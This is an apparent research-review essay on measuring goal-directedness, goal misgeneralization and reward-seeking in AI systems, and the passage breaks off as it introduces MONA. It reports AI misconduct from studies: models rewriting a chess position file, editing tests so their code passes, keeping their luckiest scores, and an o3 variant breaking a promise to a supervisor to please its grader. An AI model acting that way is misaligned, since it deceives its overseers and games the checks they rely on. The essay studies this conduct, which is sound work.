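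Another study fits this account. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computation to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this result with agents' progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

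However, the two large searches differed in much more than their evaluators. The Navier–Stokes agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than either model in Epoch AI's experiment. The agents also had far more computation, a stored copy of the internet and help from staff. OpenAI tried several famous problems and concentrated on the one that looked most promising, while Epoch AI fixed its task in advance.

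The exact checker also doesn't explain how the agents found the proof, because in OpenAI's account the Lean work came afterwards. During the 88 hours, they probably relied mostly on their own judgement of which ideas were worth pursuing. In Epoch AI's experiment, newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match its score, which suggests they had trouble carrying out ideas as well as choosing them. An experiment could isolate the evaluator's effect by giving one model the same problems and budget and changing only what scores its work. Yu and colleagues come closer to this, on a much smaller scale.

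### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests a more general kind of judgement, because the agent has to work out the goal. The benchmark is a set of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The agent sees the grid and the available actions, but nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level. Reaching the next level is the only sign of success.

Scores depend on efficiency. If typical human testers need $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the level scores $(h/a)^2$, up to a limit slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the typical tester scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

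At its release in March 2026, no frontier model scored more than 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* and its other reports show:

| Date | Model | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not specified |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | adapted to OpenAI's models |
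| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | not specified |

On the standard setup alone, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains how ARC Prize made the human baseline easier to match in April, but this change can't account for much of the rise. Even doubling the number of actions in the baseline would only have raised the March score from 0.5% to 2%.

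The *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, made a large difference from the start. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a specially designed harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0% either way. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can present the same game as images, grids of symbols or descriptions of objects, and that the benchmark doesn't specify which.

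Memory mattered even more than presentation for OpenAI's models. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When they kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

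GPT-6 Astra's results show how memory can replace fresh reasoning. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its score in this setup rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, although it scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, including none. Once the model has worked out a game's rules and kept them, it probably needs little further reasoning per move, much as an agent with good stored values needs little search.

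In a separate test that let it run code, Astra also built a literal search, writing programs to read the board, model the rules and plan routes. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one solver for navigation, another for combat and a third for moving patrols, then compared their predictions with what happened on the board. Astra supplied the world model and the goal, and relied on ordinary search algorithms for lookahead depth.

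These scores count against a strict reading of the ARC Prize Foundation's claim that reasoning models depend on knowledge of the field, because the games avoid language and outside knowledge. But developers may have trained newer models on similar games. The foundation had found signs of this with its earlier puzzles, when Gemini 3 matched numbers to the correct colours although the prompt never explained the code. The games also have fixed rules and clear endings, so completing a level gives exact feedback. Astra had to discover each game's goal, but it didn't have to judge whether it had reached it.

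## Whether longer reasoning makes a model's behaviour more consistent

A model that fails a level of ARC-AGI-3 may be unable to work out the rules, may be pursuing a goal other than reaching the next level, or may have no stable goal. Its score is the same in each case, so researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness separately from success.

### Two measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer could predict an agent's choices by assuming that it has a particular goal. In their example, a mouse moves left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no theory about the mouse would give each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes slips can give the cheese side 0.8. The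 score is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability:

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.19$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score $\log 2$, or 0.69, the most that a single choice between two directions allows. For a policy $\pi$ and a goal $U$, the general formula is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid s_D) - \log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

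where the sum covers the agent's decisions $D$, $s_D$ is what it observes before each one, and $n_D$ is the number of options. Each candidate $\pi'$ is the most random policy that reaches some level of success at $U$. Including every level lets a clumsy agent count as goal-directed.

The score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. An experimenter can therefore find signs of a long-term goal in the agent's short-term effects on its surroundings.

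Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's return, $R_0$ is the return from random actions, and $R_c$ is the best return that the model's abilities allow. Everitt and colleagues estimate $R_c$ by testing those abilities separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, but it can learn their heights only by taking noisy measurements, which it may repeat. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured as accurately as it did in that test. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own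 16 cm, the model would score 0.5.

Most of the eight models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't use their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it was building a tower than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to bring out its full abilities. The score, which measures how fully a model uses its abilities, ranked the models in roughly the same order on four tasks, so it seems to reflect a fairly stable trait.

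A low score can still have more than one cause. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model pursuing brevity would appear less goal-directed when building towers. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese has no best route, so its behaviour looks random. If both directions lead into a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach it also looks random. MacDermott and colleagues partly anticipate these cases, since they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none.

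The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals can predict the same movements. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded a simulated agent for reaching any square in a goal region and made the region larger. The agent headed for the nearest squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares explained its behaviour better than the goal it actually had.

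Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. This is a reason to distrust a single overall score for goal-directedness, but experimenters can still make comparisons when they fix the goal and the setting beforehand, as Everitt and colleagues did.

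### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, fix the goal in this way and look only at failures. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the gap between the model's average response and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its responses around that average. *Error-incoherence* is total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time, and 1 if its errors average out completely.

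One version of the split suits multiple-choice questions. Each response becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and the error is the squared distance from the correct list. Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model answers ten times:

| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
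| 4 A, 6 B | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 4 A, 2 B, 2 C, 2 D | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the second row, the average response is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the squared bias is $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$. The third model is wrong as often as the second but gives different wrong answers, which raises the variance share. The fourth model has the highest variance share of all, although it is wrong much less often and its only wrong answer is B, the same as the second model's. In this version of the split, a model that gives one particular wrong answer with probability $p$, and is otherwise right, has an error-incoherence of $1-p$.

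The paper's main results use a related split based on the KL divergence, and the frontier models stated a probability for each option instead of choosing one. Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with the different versions.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. For science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), they took three samples with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The models also tried to fix bugs in real software (SWE-bench), where the error depends on which automatic tests the code passes. Other questions were about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Some of these were open-ended and had no target answer, so the researchers converted the responses into vectors and measured only their spread.

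### How reasoning length matters

On every task, models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4, for example, responded differently in nearly every sample when asked an open-ended question about being disconnected.

But models reason longer on harder questions, so an apparent effect of length could be an effect of difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the responses to each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent.

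This comparison controls for the question but still doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can support more. Longer responses would then vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering. A model may also write more because it is already confused.

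Varying the reasoning budget is a better test of whether longer reasoning causes a change in consistency. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger budgets, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short responses. Larger budgets thus seem to make most of these models a little more consistent, even though an unusually long response is a sign of inconsistency. The reason is unclear because the developers haven't published how their budgets work. Hägele and colleagues think models with larger budgets may backtrack and correct themselves more.

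Combining samples had a clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 responses to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. If squared bias and variance start out equal, averaging eight responses cuts error-incoherence from 50% to 11%, so most of the remaining error is consistent. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method because it can't undo its actions and try again.

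Choosing among samples can have a similar effect when the evaluator is flawed. In the earlier best-of-n example, the verifier overrated one rare wrong answer. If the model's other answers are all correct, drawing 1,024 samples instead of one makes failures more frequent, with the system returning that wrong answer 64% of the time. It also makes them more consistent, with error-incoherence falling from 99.9% to 36%.

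### How model size matters

Model size had a mixed effect. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As size increased, errors became less incoherent on the easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a simple program that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The transformers learned to predict the program's next step from its current position. In the test, each transformer followed its own predictions, so any mistake changed the position its next prediction started from. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. They conclude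 that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This is a deliberately built mesa-optimizer whose training data has a single correct objective, so nothing in the experiment encouraged it to learn a different one. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), another LessWrong post, adds that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability. That bias therefore reveals little about models that can reach the intended goal but pursue another.

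### Does inconsistency lower the risk?

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their revised blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

RobertM objects that a share of error doesn't measure the error's size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent" and yet almost always achieve its goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replies that this would still be a much better position, because any goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would differ between copies and over time.

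The last row of the worked example is a problem for this reply, because that model's errors are 90% variance yet all identical. A model that sabotaged one task in a hundred, always for the same purpose, could have an error-incoherence of 99%. High variance shows that most attempts don't end in the same failure, but the failures that do occur may still serve the same aim. Researchers would have to compare the wrong outcomes with each other to find out.

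RobertM also argues that the paper leaves out deceptive models, which would look friendly during testing. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would count as biased because it consistently reaches an outcome its developers don't want. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but if it behaves well whenever anyone measures it, the measurements won't capture the bias or the variance.

Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player makes each move a third of the time, which would count as variance in a measure that compared its moves across games.

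One commenter defended the inference, arguing that if AI systems became very good at pursuing goals before they acquired the right ones, their failures should be consistent, because a capable agent with a wrong goal has little reason to act differently each time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against that scenario, though the commenter called it extremely weak. That seems about right for models from 2025, most of which were answering questions with known answers.

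Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name than "coherence", and the revised versions use "error-incoherence" instead. Sohl-Dickstein maintained that the effect of task length is extremely robust and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

Hägele and colleagues split a model's bias into two gaps, one between its average behaviour and its training objective, and the other between that objective and what the developers wanted. The first gap and the variance may both shrink as models become more capable, but more capable models will also pursue a badly chosen objective more reliably. The paper therefore recommends more work on poorly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

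### Behaviour and internal representations on a grid

An agent can also behave inconsistently while pursuing a single goal if it is unsure where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

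The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its moves also varied more between runs on harder grids, which fits the pattern Hägele and colleagues found. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. This bias away from the goal in the prompt is small but systematic, and it would be hard to detect from the overall accuracy of 97.2%.

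Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned, the probe identified about 75% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, but was worse at finding walls. They then checked whether the model's bad moves would have been good ones on the map decoded by the probe.

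| Wall density | Optimal on the true grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Bad moves that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged across conditions, 57.9% of the bad moves fit the decoded map, so many of them may come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a weak or unstable goal. Some of these matches are probably chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well overall than the true grid did, which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

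After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60%, while a second probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Predictions for sequences of five or more moves were better before the reasoning than after it, but even the earlier predictions got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The reasoning seems to have prepared the model for its next move more than for a long plan, much as in four-in-a-row.

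These findings show what a probe can read, which may differ from what the model uses. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's choices by altering its internal activity, but only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

### Unintended strategies that recur

Reasoning models sometimes adopt the same unintended strategy repeatedly. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models tampered with the game, for example by rewriting the file that stored the position. This is *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the wording of a task in a way its designers didn't intend. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often did it unprompted, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only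 after being told that normal play wouldn't work.

The tampering took planning and served the stated goal of winning, so it doesn't look like an accident. More recently, in an Epoch AI experiment, two models from different developers kept the luckiest scores from repeated training runs. Training that rewards high scores could encourage such strategies in many models at once.

Error-incoherence could easily understate this kind of consistency. If a model rewrote the board in 30% of its games and played fairly in the rest, 70% of its error would count as variance, even if it edited the same file in the same way each time it rewrote the board.

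## CoinRun: when skill carries over to new levels and the goal does not

An agent can behave as intended throughout training, then pursue an unintended goal when conditions change. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The coin was the only source of reward, and it was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal other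 than the one its developers intended.

Even an agent that can't see the coin will often touch it by accident, so the share of coins collected can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.5%. They think the small difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

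When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find them anywhere in the level.

Variety helped less in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues widened the area where the cheese could appear during training, but agents kept relying on the corner until the area was quite large. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, which used up keys. After training with twice as many chests as keys, they went out of their way to collect every key, even when there were twice as many keys as chests. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals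 that are easier to recognise than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback.

### What the critic valued

The training method used two learned functions. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a value function that training uses to improve the actor. After training, the actor plays without the critic.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In training, the coin and the wall at the end of the level had appeared together at every reward, and the critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level.

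When agents could pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before it, but the actor ran on through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had therefore learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Neither goal was the coin, even though both functions were trained together on the same correct rewards.

The agents were networks that turned the current screen directly into an action, without search. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. The result shows that an agent can skilfully pursue an unintended goal without lookahead.

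The CoinRun experiment doesn't directly show what a searching agent would do. If someone added a short search with an accurate simulator and used this critic to score the end points, the agent would probably head for the wall, and stop there even if it could pass through. A deeper search would help only if it also included the correct reward for touching the coin; otherwise it would just find a better route to the wall. A planner that learns to predict rewards from the same training levels, as MuZero would, could associate the reward with the coin, the wall or both.

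Correcting the evaluator took comparatively little extra training. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm from the company Aligned AI to compare screens from the training levels with unlabelled screens from 50 levels where the coin had moved. The algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at two images. After 100,000 more training steps with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions, without human help, got it in 65.4%. The standard agent had trained for 200 million steps, so it probably already had most of the skill needed for the new goal.

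### Do capabilities generalize further than values?

Nate Soares predicted something similar on a much larger scale in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in domains far from their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, do. Soares thinks their capabilities will generalize at that point but their alignment with human intentions will not.

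The argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky also makes, depends on a difference between the feedback an agent gets on its abilities and on its goals. An agent with a false belief about physics makes wrong predictions, and an agent that plans badly fails to get what it was aiming for. The agent can learn from either failure in any environment. A wrong goal causes no such failure. When a CoinRun agent reaches the wall, its prediction was right and its plan worked. Only the training reward can reveal the error, and only in levels where the coin and the wall are apart.

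Neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" to generalize. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that this bias helps much less with "acting aligned with human values". On this view, the main difficulty isn't that an AI will be confused about what its supervisors want.

Beren Millidge argued for the opposite conclusion in 2024, on the grounds that judging outcomes is easier to learn than bringing them about. Most people can tell whether a meal is good, including many who couldn't cook it. Reward models are often smaller and easier to train than the models they judge. Language models also learn a lot about human values from text, long before they can act competently. An AI's evaluator might therefore be reliable in situations that its planning can't yet handle.

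There is some evidence for this in mathematics. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained reward models to evaluate solutions, using human labels only for the three easier levels of a set of competition problems. The models' scores could still improve performance on the two hardest levels, either by selecting among finished answers or by serving as the reward in further training.

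In later experiments by Yu and colleagues, however, verifiers helped small searches on unfamiliar, harder problems but made large searches perform worse than repeated sampling. An evaluator may therefore transfer well enough to guide a small search but not a large one. These experiments also keep the goal fixed, since a correct solution means the same thing for easy and hard problems. They test whether an evaluator stays accurate about that goal, whereas CoinRun tests which of two goals it learned.

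Another reason CoinRun is weak evidence against Millidge is that its agents started with no knowledge and learned from pixels and a single reward, so they had little reason to distinguish a coin from the wall beside it. A language model would already know that the coin matters in such a game, but Millidge's argument from ease of learning doesn't settle whether it would act on that knowledge.

Soares's claim about capabilities also needs qualifying. A search procedure works the same way in a new environment, but its results depend on learned judgements. When MuZero's agents faced new mazes, even a perfect simulator couldn't make up for a policy and value function that had not generalized. Feedback can correct such judgements only after the agent has acted in the new environment and learned from the results. CoinRun's agents could dodge enemies in new levels because they had trained on 100,000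 similar levels.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review by Steven Byrnes, traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about supervision. If people keep checking what an AI does, they can correct its goals as well as its skills. An AI that learns by itself gets feedback mostly on its predictions and plans. Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides but ends up mostly pessimistic.

### Three ways for an evaluator to be wrong

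So far we have considered only whether an evaluator generalizes, but how it fails also matters. Suppose a planner must choose between a route to the coin, worth 10, and a route to the wall, worth 0.

An evaluator with *noise* is right on average but adds an independent random error to each score. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the planner wrongly picks the wall about 8% of the time. If it averages four independent estimates for each route, the error rate falls to 0.2%. The mistakes are scattered, so they don't make the planner pursue another goal.

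An evaluator with a *blind spot* is right except in one kind of situation. For example, it might miss coins that lie next to an enemy, in a game where this happens in 8% of levels. Averaging can't remove this error, so the planner fails in the same levels each time but still goes for the coin in the other 92%. Searching further can help, as it did for KataGo, if the search reaches positions that the evaluator scores correctly.

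An evaluator with a *consistent wrong goal* gives the wall 10 and the coin 0 in every level, so the planner chooses the wall whenever the two are in different places. A better world model or a deeper search makes the planner more likely to reach the wall, even past unfamiliar obstacles. Of the three failures, only this one produces coherent pursuit of an unintended goal when combined with search.

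The boundary between the last two isn't sharp. If overrated side passages like the one on the small map appeared on every map, the planner would behave as though finding them were its goal. An experimenter can investigate this by moving the overrated feature and checking whether the agent follows it.

Langosco and colleagues tried a formal test of goal pursuit on artificial paths through a grid. The test compares the explanation that an agent is heading for some square, with occasional slips, against the explanation that a simple rule is reacting to whatever is directly ahead. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent produced the paths that led to the goal's old position, and the same probability for paths to the correct goal. For paths that wandered randomly until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The test can therefore detect that an agent is pursuing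 a goal, but not whether the goal is the right one.

### When the grader becomes the goal

Moving the coin during training works because an agent that runs to the wall then loses reward. An agent can instead aim for whatever the *grader*, the automatic process that scores its work, will reward. This unintended goal never loses reward, however varied the training is. As long as the agent predicts the grader correctly and the grader rewards what the developers want, the agent behaves exactly like one with the intended goal.

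Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and memos, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, for example, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and the users prefer double ones, while the other version reverses this. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference above the users'.

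The documents have to set the two preferences against each other. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models sometimes inferred that the others would want the same thing. Writing $R$ for how often a copy uses a given style, the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants it}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader opposes it})$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$ and the users, or another party, always want the opposite of what the grader wants.

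Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

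They also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool, but it needed the tool to succeed. The documents said that the grader rewarded one of these and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the other. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
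|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who tested it only in that condition would have concluded that training had improved it.

One example the researchers picked from the late version's reasoning bears on Millidge's argument. The model recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded broken commitments as failures. It then predicted that an honest report would fail the automatic tests, made the promise and broke it. The model knew what its developers wanted, but it chose based on how it expected to be graded. This took very little lookahead, since it compared only two courses of action.

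Aiming for the grader's approval is also a far more general goal than moving right. It applies in any task with a grader, and when the model's beliefs about the grader change, the model redirects all its existing skills accordingly. The goal doesn't specify what to do when there is no grader, and if the grader is flawed, training rewards behaviour that the developers don't want.

Training that rewards cheating seems to make a model's coding style depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

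### Why varied training might favour it

A habit can spread in training even if the reward never mentions it, provided that it tends to occur in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar{T} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, T)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $T$ is 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for others, $w$ is the weight that training gives each answer, and bars mark averages. Suppose a model considers what the grader checks in 10% of its answers, and that those answers succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If training weights answers by their success, the covariance is 0.009 and the average weight is 0.51, so the trait's share rises by 1.8 points to 11.8%. After 20 such rounds, it reaches 81%.

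Real training is more complicated, but the paper found the same direction of change in a small artificial policy. Traits that accompanied high-quality actions became more common and those that accompanied poor ones became rarer, even though the reward function was the same in every case.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research in December 2026, gives a broader framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The example shows why this is plausible. Considering the grader multiplies its odds by 1.2 in each round, or by about 38 over 20 rounds. Suppose that a shortcut specific to one environment multiplies its own odds by 1.5 in each round spent there. If all 20 rounds take place in that environment,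 the shortcut's odds grow far more, by a factor of over 3,000. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten environments with different shortcuts, each shortcut's odds grow only 2.25 times, because it gets two rounds, while the odds of considering the grader still grow about 38 times.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. The required variety plotted against that starting probability is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the probability multiplies the required variety by roughly the same factor.

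Hubinger and colleagues had similarly used variety to explain why training might produce search, which also works across many environments. If both arguments are right, varied training would favour general search and a general goal together. It would remove substitute goals such as reaching the end wall, which lead to lower reward in some levels, and leave the goal that never does.

The evidence from large models is still thin. Højmark and colleagues studied a single reinforcement learning run, used mostly short programming tasks, and found mixed results on two of their four main sets of tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the variety of training tasks explains the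 different results. Training some copies of one model on a narrow set of tasks and others on a broad set, with the same amount of computation, would test the prediction more directly.

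## MONA: training for the next step with far-sighted approval

A model that aims for a high grade can do more damage if it can act now to raise a later grade, for example by disabling a sensor and later exploiting the blind spot. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*. The agent earns a high return from an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. In single-step reward hacking, one unwanted action earns a high reward.

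Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacks, whether or not anyone can detect them. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices.

### Two training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in situation $s_t$ to choose the action $a$ that maximises its expected return:

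$$r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

MONA leaves out the later rewards and trains the agent to maximise

$$r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)$$

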